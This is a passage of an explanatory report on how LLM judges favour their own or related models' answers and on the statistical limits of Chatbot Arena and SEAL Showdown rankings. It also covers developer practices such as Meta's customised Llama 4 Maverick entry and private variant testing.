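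The two studies differ on whether reasoning helps. Chen and colleagues found that judges favoured their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict, and least often when they reasoned at length. With the control in place, Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, and the Qwen models' self-preference seemed to increase. Both results could be right, because reasoning may help a judge find the correct answer, which reduces errors of every sort, without making it more impartial about the errors that remain.

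### Models trained on the judge's answers

Li and colleagues tested the bias towards a judge's pupils directly. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. They started from base versions of both models, to avoid any style picked up in earlier fine-tuning. The three teachers then judged the students on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. For two of the Mistral copies on AlpacaEval, the win rates were:

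| Judge | GPT-4o's student | Gemini's student |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.8% | 63.2% |

Both judges evaluated the same answers, but each preferred its own student. GPT-4o's student was 36 points ahead on the arena's scale when GPT-4o was the judge and 94 points behind when the other model was.

Li and colleagues summarise such results in a preference leakage score. For each student, they average the win rates from the two judges, then calculate the percentage by which the win rate from its own teacher exceeds that average. GPT-4o gave its own student 55.1%, which is 19.9% above that student's average of 45.95%. The excess for Gemini's student is 16.9%, and the score is the mean of the two, 18.4%. On Arena-Hard, the same pair scored 28.7%.

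GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored close to zero with both student models. On AlpacaEval, which has no ties, this means the two judges gave nearly the same win rates. They may both have been impartial, or they may both have favoured the same style. The score can't distinguish these cases, because it measures only the disagreement between two judges.

The closer the judge was to the model that wrote the training data, the stronger the effect:

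| Relationship to the judge | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training data | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote it | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote it (GPT-4o, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | 8.9% |
| A model from another series in the family wrote it (GPT-4o, with GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge) | 2.8% |

The scores are averages that also include Gemini models with the equivalent relationships. Vicuna resembles the last two rows because it learned mainly from ChatGPT and GPT-4 judged it, so leakage probably explains only a small part of its score. Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 rated Guanaco highly even though Guanaco had not learned from GPT text.

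The training method made a large difference too. Fine-tuning on the judge's answers produced a score of 23.6%, compared with only 5.2% for DPO on the judge's choices between two answers. Zephyr's second round of training was DPO of this kind. A small leak could still matter for a claim like Starling's, which rested on a tiny lead on MT-Bench. However, Li and colleagues tested only pairwise comparisons, not marks out of ten like those on MT-Bench.

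Mixing the teacher's answers with human-written ones, or with answers from many models, weakened the judge's bias towards the student roughly in proportion to how much was mixed in, but no amount of the teacher's answers was clearly safe. The smallest students tended to benefit from the bias slightly more than larger ones, possibly because they learn recurring features such as format most easily.

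Judges seem to favour their own students' answers without recognising them. When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their students' answers, they did about as well as guessing. The answers did have recognisable features, since a small classifier trained for the task picked the right student out of three 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to neutralise their style while keeping the meaning cut the leakage score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing the formatting had almost the same effect. The bias was weakest on maths questions and stronger on writing and programming. These results fit a preference for familiar style and formatting better than they fit recognition of the student, and imitation models are good at acquiring both features.

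The evidence from real leaderboards is much weaker. Among 41 models on both AlpacaEval 2 and the arena, the three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. GPT-4 Turbo itself ranked one place higher. Li and colleagues consider this a substantial effect, but the Vicuna average reflects a difference of only four places in total across three models, and differences in the prompts could easily account for it.

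### Which way does the bias run?

A judge that favours familiar text should favour its own most, so the effect of this bias on an imitator's score depends on the opponent. Suppose GPT-4's bias adds 60 arena points to the score of its own answers, 40 to an imitator's and none to unrelated models'. Suppose also that people rate the imitator equal to an unrelated open model, 30 points below a proprietary model from another company and 100 points below GPT-4.

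| Imitator's opponent | Imitator's win rate with people | With GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 33% |
| Unrelated open model | 50% | 56% |
| Another company's proprietary model | 46% | 51% |

The judge's bias makes the imitator's results look worse against GPT-4 but better against every other model. In the last row, the bias turns a small deficit into a small lead, which a developer could announce as parity with a proprietary model.

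On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so every model is in the situation described in the first row. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own text, all the win rates are too low, but an imitator's falls by less than an unrelated model's. The benchmark would then understate every open model against GPT-4 Turbo and also rank some of them too high. A reader who noticed only the first effect might reasonably conclude that the benchmark is biased against open models.

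It is harder to tell which model this bias would have favoured in the comparison between Vicuna and ChatGPT. ChatGPT was closely related to GPT-4, and Vicuna was trained to imitate ChatGPT, so a preference for familiar text would have helped both. If it helped ChatGPT more, it made Vicuna's "90%" too low. In the imitation experiments by Gudibande and colleagues, GPT-4 favoured ChatGPT over its imitators slightly more than crowd workers did, but GPT-4 may also have noticed factual errors that the workers missed.

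### Unrelated judges, panels and human checks

The obvious remedy is to use a judge with no connection to either model. Gemini, for example, would be a poor judge between its own student and GPT-4o's. A neutral judge can be hard to find because most developers don't disclose their training data and the influence can be indirect. In the second row of the leakage table, GPT-4o's student generated the training data for a new student, and GPT-4o still favoured the new student.

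When each side has a related judge, reporting both verdicts at least shows the size of the problem. The midpoint of the two verdicts for GPT-4o's student is 46%, which would be right if the judges were equally biased. Three annotators who compared answers to 100 of the questions found a stronger bias in Gemini than in GPT-4o, which suggests that the true figure is somewhat higher. But with 100 questions, a human win rate near 50% is uncertain by about ten points either way, which is as large as the bias.

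A panel combines the verdicts of several judges. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, formed one from three small models by different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On Arena-Hard prompts, the ranking from the panel's average scores was closer to the arena's than GPT-4's ranking was, with Kendall rank correlations of 0.78 and 0.67 respectively. (Kendall's correlation usually gives lower values than Spearman's.) GPT-4 ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the arena ranked it fourth.

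On questions with reference answers, the researchers compared each judge's accuracy scores with those from human annotators. The differences had a standard deviation of 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone. On one of these tests, each model that also served as a judge scored itself more generously than any other judge scored it. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo.

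The panel's gain over the best single small judge was modest. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with people, corrected for chance, was 0.763, compared with 0.749 for Haiku alone and 0.627 for GPT-4. A prompt telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its score to 0.725, so the instructions accounted for much of its deficit. Verga and colleagues work at Cohere, which makes Command R, one of the judges and one of the models tested.

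Averaging the scores of a panel of judges dilutes a bias that only one judge has. If one of three judges overrates by nine points a model trained on its answers, and the others are impartial, the panel overrates that model by three points. If all three overrate it by nine points, so does the panel, and their agreement makes the result look more trustworthy than it is.

Majority voting has the same limit. Suppose each of three judges is wrong on 30% of comparisons. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 22%. If instead a familiar style misleads all three together on 20% of comparisons, always in the imitator's favour, and their other errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 23%. That is only slightly worse, but adding judges misled by the same style can never bring the error rate below 20%, and most of the errors now favour the imitator.

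A panel of judges is likely to share a bias if its members were trained on the same model's answers, even if different companies released them. Three open-weight judges fine-tuned on GPT-4's text may be little more informative than one. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, which gave similar win rates in the leakage tests, might be a poor pair for this reason. Judges from unrelated families can also share a preference for length or formatting.

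Human votes can reveal a bias that the judges share, which agreement among the judges can't. Li and colleagues collected human-labelled comparisons involving models related to GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the related model than wrongly rejected it. This difference equals GPT-4's sensitivity minus its specificity, in percentage points, and would be zero if its errors favoured neither side.

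| Remedy | Difference between the two error rates |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Reasoning step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One correction for all comparisons | 20.7 |
| Corrections estimated from similar comparisons | 7.3 |

Neither warning the judge nor paraphrasing helped, although rewriting had reduced the leakage score in the other experiment. A single correction for all comparisons made the bias slightly worse. The most successful method estimated the bias separately for each kind of comparison, using similar examples held back for the purpose. To use this method on a new open model, a developer needs comparisons that resemble that model's own, and can't simply reuse a correction measured on Vicuna.

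## How small a difference can the arena detect?

Researchers use human votes to check LLM judges, but rankings built from those votes also have errors. Random errors shrink as votes accumulate. Telling a 10-point lead from no lead takes about 4,600 decisive votes between two models, and showing that two equal models are within 10 points of each other takes about 10,000. Other errors stay the same size however many people vote. Graduate students who fact-checked a sample of arena battles gave GPT-4 Turbo a lead over the open-weight Llama-2-13B that was 75 to 116 points larger than the visitors' votes implied.

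### From votes to scores

To fit the Bradley-Terry model, LMSYS looks for the set of scores that makes the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. If s is a model's score, the computer maximises the sum, over all decisive battles, of

log [1 / (1 + 10^(−(s of winner − s of loser)/400))].

Suppose models A, B and C have each met 20 times, with no ties:

| Pair | Votes | Observed win rate | Fitted win rate |
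|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 12 to 8 | 60% | 64% |
| B against C | 12 to 8 | 60% | 64% |
| A against C | 16 to 4 | 80% | 76% |

The best-fitting scores put A 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C. No three scores can reproduce all three results exactly. A 60% win rate corresponds to a 70-point lead, so going by the first two rows, A should lead C by about 141 points, but the 80% win rate in the last row corresponds to a lead of 241. The fitted scores instead make each model's expected number of wins equal its actual number. A won 28 of its 40 battles, and its fitted win rates of 64% against B and 76% against C give 0.64 × 20 + 0.76 × 20 = 28.

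The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −32 to 232 points for A's lead over B, so these votes don't establish that A is better. A's lead over C is clear, at 200 points give or take 140. The battles with C also make the comparison between A and B more precise. The margin of error for that comparison would be about 155 points instead of 132 if it used only the 20 direct votes between A and B.

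LMSYS first used the Elo system, in which ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose two models start with equal ratings, each wins once, and no single result can move a rating by more than 32 points. The first winner gains 16 points. The second result is then a slight upset, so it moves the ratings 17.5 points the other way, and the more recent winner finishes three points ahead. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) explains that Elo gives recent comparisons more weight, while Bradley-Terry weights all comparisons equally. Giving recent games more weight makes sense for a chess player who improves, but much less sense for a model that stays the same.

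*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the arena counts a tie as half a win for each model. This brings the models' scores closer together. If model A beat model B 12 times, lost 8 times and tied 20 times, its win rate against B would be 55%, rather than the 60% it would have without the ties. Leaving ties out would keep the 60% but discard the evidence that voters often saw no difference.

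LMSYS computes its confidence intervals with "sandwich" standard errors, which remain valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula doesn't describe the votes exactly. In that case, they measure the uncertainty in the best-fitting score, but they don't correct a wrong prediction for a particular pair of models. With 50 models, two or three separate 95% intervals would probably miss the true score, so LMSYS widens the intervals it uses for ranking until all of them are likely to contain the true scores at once.

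LMSYS designed the resulting ranks so that they are unlikely to place any model too low, but they can easily place one too high, especially if it has few votes. LMSYS notes that reversing the rule would make the ranks unlikely to place any model too high.

LMSYS also proposed choosing pairs of models according to how much one more vote would reduce the uncertainty. Under this rule, a pair with 100 votes is about 1,000 times as likely to be chosen as an equally variable pair with 10,000. In a simulation based on past votes, estimating the head-to-head win rates to a set precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairs. The rule saved far fewer votes when estimating the scores themselves (16,400 against 17,200). The fit gives extra weight to votes on rarely shown pairs so that frequently shown pairs don't dominate the scores.

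### How many votes a small lead takes

A 10-point lead means an expected win rate of 51.4%. For two closely matched models with n decisive votes between them, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25 / n),

which falls to 1.4 percentage points when n is about 4,600. An observed win rate of 51.4% would then just exclude 50%. But if the true lead is 10 points, the observed one will be smaller about half the time, so a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about twice as many votes.

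| Lead in points | Expected win rate | Votes for an observed lead of this size to exclude 50% | Votes for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 18,600 | 37,900 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 4,600 | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 190 | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 50 | 100 |

These vote counts include only decisive votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.8 million arena battles from May 2023 to August 2024 and found that 18.7% ended in a tie and 17.0% in "both are bad". At those rates, it takes about 7,200 battles to get 4,600 decisive votes.

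Few pairs of models meet that often, so most comparisons rely on shared opponents. If two models never meet but both face the same well-measured opponents of similar strength, each needs about 9,300 decisive votes to match the precision of 4,600 direct ones, or four times as many in total. Confirming the six-point differences between Kimi K3 and several of its proprietary neighbours in Arena's 2026 table would take about 13,000 direct decisive votes per pair.

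Noise alone can separate identical models in the arena's rankings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh and colleagues describe submitting two copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small open-weight model, under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them.

### Testing for equality

Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap, though readers often take overlap to mean that the models are equal. Suppose two models are 15 points apart and each score has an independent margin of error of 10 points. The intervals overlap, but the margin for the difference is 10 × √2, or about 14 points, so the lead is statistically significant. Even when a difference isn't significant, the models may not be equal, because there may be too few votes to detect the gap.

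An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. The developer first states the largest difference that would still count as equal, such as 20 points either way, or a win rate between 47.1% and 52.9%. After the vote, the developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the win rate. If the whole interval lies inside the stated range, the test supports equality, with at most a 5% risk of accepting two models that really differ by more than the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each end of the range separately at the 5% level.)

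Here are three possible results for an open model against a proprietary one, with a margin of 20 points:

| Open model's wins | Win rate | 90% interval in points | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 129 of 260 | 49.6% | −38 to +33 | Too few votes to tell |
| 1,290 of 2,600 | 49.6% | −14 to +9 | Equal within the margin |
| 10,200 of 20,000 | 51.0% | +3 to +11 | Slightly better, and equal within the margin |

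An ordinary significance test would show no significant difference in the first two rows, and someone careless could announce both as parity. In the third row, the open model is detectably better, but by too little to matter to someone who chose a 20-point margin.

Two equal models need about 2,600 decisive votes to have an 80% chance of passing with a 20-point margin, and about 10,300 with a 10-point margin. The developer has to choose the margin before seeing the votes, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. A sensible margin depends on the use. Someone who would save 90% of the cost by switching might accept a 50-point deficit, while someone choosing between two free models has no reason to.

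### One score for every opponent

All of this arithmetic assumes that a single score predicts a model's results against every opponent. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on the same public log of arena votes. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, although their results against shared opponents implied a win rate of 60.3%.

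Bakshi and colleagues measured this effect as a multiplier on the log-odds. It was 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes of model from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A multiplier of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 55% into 57%, and 70% into 76%. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that voters compare near-copies on the few details that differ, so a small improvement stands out. Related models also tied in 43% to 44% of battles, compared with 35% for unrelated models.

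For unrelated models, the results implied by shared opponents matched the direct results almost exactly, and correcting for family resemblance barely changed the order of the leaderboard. Most comparisons between open and proprietary models are between unrelated models. Imitation models could be an exception, because Bakshi and colleagues also found more decisive votes between models with similar wording. An imitator of ChatGPT might therefore lose to ChatGPT more often than the two models' scores predict.

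A stronger violation would be a cycle, in which voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) reports that three early open models, RWKV-4-Raven-14B, ChatGLM-6B and GPT4All-13B-Snoozy, violate even the weakest form of consistent ordering. No set of scores can reproduce such preferences, but an apparent cycle can arise by chance when each pair has few votes.

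### What people ask

A model's score is also an average over whatever visitors ask. LMSYS sorted arena prompts by topic and compared GPT-4 with the open-weight Llama-2-70B-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, 66.7% on writing poetry and 53.3% on recommending films. On the arena's scale, 96.7% corresponds to a lead of nearly 600 points and 53.3% to a lead of about 23, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 30 prompts.

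The order of two models can reverse when the mix of prompts changes. Suppose an open model wins 55% of everyday requests against a proprietary rival but only 40% of coding requests. The open model leads with 52% if coding makes up a fifth of the prompts, but trails with 49% if it makes up two-fifths. Scale AI's leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, showed a reversal of this kind in September 2025. The ordinary version of Claude Opus 4.1 scored 26 points higher than the version that reasons at length, even though reasoning helped Claude on harder prompts.

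Singh and colleagues found that the share of arena prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. A model that handles Russian well would have gained points over this period even if its answers never changed, provided it was still in battles. Topic coverage is also uneven. Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that includes dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer.

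### Who votes, and how carefully

LMSYS expected most of its voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying new models. In the data Chen and colleagues analysed, the most active 1% of voters, identified by network address, cast 22% of the votes on models whose versions never changed.

To check the quality of the votes, LMSYS had graduate students at Berkeley recheck 160 battles without knowing which model wrote which answer. They looked up facts in search engines and spent three to five minutes on each battle. These are GPT-4 Turbo's win rates according to each group:

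| Opponent | Arena visitors | First expert | Second expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B (open-weight) | 81.2% | 89.4% | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.3% | 82.5% | 89.4% |

Visitors agreed with the experts on 73% to 83% of the battles, which LMSYS called decent quality. The experts agreed with each other more often, and LMSYS attributed most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. These oversights helped the weaker model in both rows, whether it was open or proprietary. Ten times as many visitors would make the 81.2% more precise but would not bring it closer to the experts' figures.

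### Do voters' standards change?

Chen and colleagues analyzed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed, so any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the website. The share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The rise also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair again, and adjusting for the kind of prompt hardly changed it. They concluded that people had become harder to please as they got used to better models.

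The choice between the two answers was steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, and Chen and colleagues could rule out a change of more than about two points over the seven and a half months they studied. This supports the arena's use of comparisons instead of marks. The share was less stable in 2023, when many of the early parity claims appeared. It fell by as much as nine points in the first months, though few people were voting then.

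Harsher voters can still affect scores if every undecided vote, including "both are bad", counts as half a win. Suppose the stronger model always gets two-thirds of the votes that pick a winner, but the share of such votes falls from 70% to 56%, about as much as it fell in 2024. The stronger model's overall win rate drops from 62% to 59%, and its lead shrinks from 83 rating points to 66. A weaker open model would seem to be catching up with a proprietary one, although neither model had changed and voters still preferred the same answers.

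### What happens when models retire?

The arena can't keep every old model running, and it has retired a larger share of its open models than of its proprietary ones. Retiring models does little harm if prompts stay the same and enough battles still connect the remaining models. Singh and colleagues simulated what happens when either condition fails.

The first simulation ran 1,000 battles among four models mostly on one task, then 1,000 mostly on another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. D was retired halfway through, so it missed most of the battles it would have won, and its final rank was too low. The retirement also changed the ranks of the other three models, because their scores depended partly on their results against D. The simulated models' results varied far more between tasks than most real models' results do, so the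 simulation shows how retirement can distort rankings but doesn't measure the effect on the arena.

The second simulation varied which pairs of models could meet, using 2,000 battles among seven models with known strengths. The fitted ranking matched the true one when every pair could meet, but it put four of the seven models in the wrong order when only certain pairs could.

In the extreme case, two groups of models have no battles between them. Adding 100 points to every model in one group changes no predictions within either group, so the votes can't show which group is better. The gap between the groups also has no definite value if one group wins every battle against the other, because moving them further apart always improves the fit. The scores have definite values only if, however the models are divided into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other.

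When only a few battles connect two groups of models, ratings can be compared across the groups, but not precisely. If the only connection is 20 battles between two evenly matched models, one from each group, it adds an uncertainty of about 150 points either way to every comparison between the groups. A chain of well-measured links is much more precise. Five links with independent margins of 10 points give a total margin of only about 22. Models from 2023 and 2026 may never have battled each other, so comparing them relies on such a chain and assumes that a win in 2023 reflected the same strengths as a win today.

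### Can two votes change first place?

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes they would have to remove to change the model in first place. Trying every combination of votes would take far too long, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores.

| Data | Who judged | Votes or games removed | Share of the total |
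|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | – | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | LLM | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | Visitors | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Search Arena | Visitors | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench | LLM | 40 of 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench | Experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the first row, the top two models were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. In the two votes, one of them lost to Vicuna-13B, ranked 43rd, and to StripedHyena-Nous-7B, ranked 45th. Such an upset affects a model's score up to twice as much as a loss to an equally rated model, because the higher-ranked model was expected to win.

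The result reflects how close the top two models were more than any weakness in the other 57,475 votes. If the model had 5,000 decisive votes, removing two upsets would raise its score by only about a third of a point, which is far below the smallest difference the arena can detect, as the table of sample sizes shows. Huang and colleagues also deliberately chose the most damaging votes, and losing two at random would almost never matter. But a developer who advertises first place on such a small lead is relying on a ranking that two unusual votes can decide. Even when the researchers based ranks on confidence intervals, removing a small share of votes could make a model lose sole first place.

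Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was more robust because of its expert voters and carefully designed questions. Wider gaps between scores may be a simpler explanation for much of this robustness. Huang and colleagues also found that rankings are harder to overturn when the scores are further apart, and MT-Bench had only six models, with GPT-4 well ahead of Claude-v1.

### SEAL Showdown

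SEAL Showdown has a different pool of voters. Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025) reports that they come from more than 100 countries and are unpaid, but get free access to expensive models. Scale AI verifies them and allows one account each.

The votes are less concentrated than the arena's, since people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of them. Asia accounts for 32% of users, North America for 25% and Europe for 20%. The users are still far from representative of the public, since their median age is 31 and 89% have a college education or more. Coding makes up 12% of prompts and reasoning 4%. HUMAINE, a leaderboard described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), comes closer to a representative sample. Its developers paid 23,404 people in Britain and the United States, recruiting them by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

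Showdown's first ranking had 13 entries and only one open-weight model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which shared 12th place. GPT-5 Chat led it by 113 points, for an expected win rate of 66%. By March 2026, Scale AI listed 26 entries, including several stronger open models:

| Open-weight model | Rank | Proprietary models with the same rank |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 8 | GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (reasoning version) |
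| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13 | – |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22 | o3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 25 | o4-mini |

All seven entries above Qwen were proprietary. Arena's table from later in 2026 shows much the same pattern: the best open models rank behind the leaders but level with many other proprietary models. This agreement is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on one group of voters, although both crowds mostly ask conversational questions and reward similar features of style.

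Qwen3-235B shared 8th place with GPT-5 Chat, but the reasoning version of GPT-5 ranked 24th, so a developer could have cited the table to claim either a tie with GPT-5 or a clear win over it. Presentation may explain part of the reasoning version's low rank, because Scale AI marks it with an asterisk, along with o3 and o4-mini, the two models that had lost votes for their unformatted output.

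## Have developers gamed the arena, and did its rules favour proprietary models?

Open-weight developers can game the arena too. When Meta launched its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an arena score that put it in second place. That score belonged to a customised version, and the downloadable version ranked 32nd.

At the end of that month, a group of researchers, most of them from the AI company Cohere, argued that the arena's rules favoured a few large companies. They calculated that proprietary models filled about 61% of the places in battles, and the arena's own figure was close. The two sides disagreed much more about how far private testing can raise a score. That depends on whether testing many variants gives a developer a lucky score or a better model.

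### Llama 4 Maverick

Developers have good reason to care about their rank. Willison (2025) wrote in the blog post *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by arena scores. In launch text that Willison also quoted, Meta reported a score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of Maverick. The same sentence compared Maverick's price and performance with those of other models, so a reader could easily think the score belonged to the model Meta was releasing.

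The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) tracked the rankings over the following week:

| Version of Maverick | Arena rank |
|---|---|
| Experimental | 2 |
| Experimental, with style control | 5 |
| Released | 32 |

The arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which the model gave long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered its rank by only three places. Most of the gap to 32nd place therefore seems to come from Meta's other changes, perhaps including the cheerful tone that the arena's sentiment control later detected.

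The released Maverick was better than its 32nd place suggests. The Decoder noted that many scores were nearly equal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* ranks the model 15th of the 101 that Epoch was tracking at the time of release, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Maverick did badly on long texts, scoring 28.1% on a comprehension test at 120,000 tokens, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Arena voters could hardly have noticed this, because the arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters.

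In a statement quoted by Willison, the arena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to update its policies. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta told The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimised version, one of many it experiments with. Despite that headline, heise online noted that the arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". Readers could not tell from the label that the score did not apply to the free model.

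Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied a separate accusation that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, acknowledged to the Financial Times that the launch "results were fudged a little bit." It also reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

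The score of 1417 was real, since visitors did prefer the experimental version's answers. But people choose an open-weight model because they can download and run it themselves, and the score was for a version they couldn't download.

### Private tests before a launch

*The Leaderboard Illusion* covers two million battles, 243 models and 42 developers, and one of its main subjects is private testing. The arena let developers test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish a score only for the one they chose to release.

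The arena's public data leave out the private battles. Singh and colleagues therefore used an automated browser to collect 5,864 battles from January to March 2025, and asked the models who they were. The arena discards such conversations, so this did not affect the scores. They attributed 27 private models on the main leaderboard to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for questions about images. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that Cohere's research lab corrected its figures for Google after the paper came out.

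A model's answer about who made it is weak evidence of its origin. Some of the arena's experimental models answered that they were ChatGPT, and anyone can fine-tune Llama and enter a model that still gives its name as Llama. But six of the models with code names answered that they were Meta's in more than 40 conversations each, and the arena did not dispute the count in its reply.

Arena disputed the charge of secrecy. Its *Our response* says that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many variants as the system had room for. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues reply in the paper that Cohere had never tested privately before, and entered these variants to measure the benefit.

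Arena also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Even a rule that applies to everyone favours the developers who know about it, and Singh and colleagues found no private models from academic laboratories.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" suggests that companies may have been privately testing several variants of a model before the period it sampled. In November 2024, a Google model took first place on the 14th, an OpenAI model on the 20th and another Google model on the 21st. A company is unlikely to develop two leading models one after the other within a week, so Google had probably been testing them in parallel. This evidence is indirect, and nobody outside the companies knows how many variants they tried.

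### A lucky score or a better variant?

Suppose a developer tests N variants and publishes only the best score. If the scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the expected best score is

mean + s × c(N),

where c(N) is the expected maximum of N draws, measured in standard deviations. Its value is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The first few variants therefore help most.

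The scores vary for two reasons. Each variant has a limited number of votes, which adds noise, and the variants may also differ in how much people like them. These combine as

s = √(noise² + real spread²).

With 3,000 decisive votes against equally strong opponents, the noise has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. If the variants are identical, the entire gain from picking the best is luck. Otherwise, the real part of the gain is the real spread squared divided by s squared. For 27 variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives:

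| Real spread between variants (standard deviation) | Best score's expected lead over the average variant | Real improvement | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| 10 points | 24 | 17 | 7 |
| 20 points | 42 | 38 | 4 |

The more the variants differ, the more the developer gains by testing them, and the less of that gain is luck.

The two sides' estimates of the boost from luck were closer than their public argument suggests. Arena calculated a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it replaces c(N) with √(2 ln N), an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The exact c(50) gives 14 points.

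Singh and colleagues get their larger figures by assuming that the variants really differ. Their main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but a summary box reports about 100 points from ten. By the formula above, these gains imply standard deviations of 27 and 65 points respectively, so they can't both come from the same simulation. Arena correctly objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily instead of measuring it.

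The paper's real-world tests give a little evidence about the true spread. The two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, described earlier, finished 17 points apart. Arena replied that their confidence intervals overlapped and that the paper had omitted those intervals. The revised paper includes them, and the margin of error on the difference is about 30 points, so noise can explain the gap. But a developer who publishes the higher of two such scores still gains about six points on average.

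Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. The variants scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. That 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error, so the variants probably did differ. Taken at face value, it implies a real spread of about 24 points. One pair is too little data for a reliable estimate, but it makes the 20-point spread in one of the paper's examples look reasonable.

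Arena argues that pre-release testing helps developers find their best models, which benefits their users. This is a good defence if most of the gain is real, but the developer must also release the winning variant, which Meta did not do with Maverick. That variant must also serve users' purposes better, not just please arena voters more. A developer choosing among 27 variants by arena score may pick the one with the longest answers or the most emoji.

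Private testing also makes developers hard to compare. Suppose company A's variants average 1,200 points and company B's average 1,220, both with a real spread of 20. A tests 27 variants and publishes the best, while B enters one. A's expected score is 1,242, of which only four points are luck, so a buyer is right to pick A's model over B's, at least by the arena's standard. But this doesn't make A better at building models, because B's expected score would have been 1,262 with the same amount of testing.

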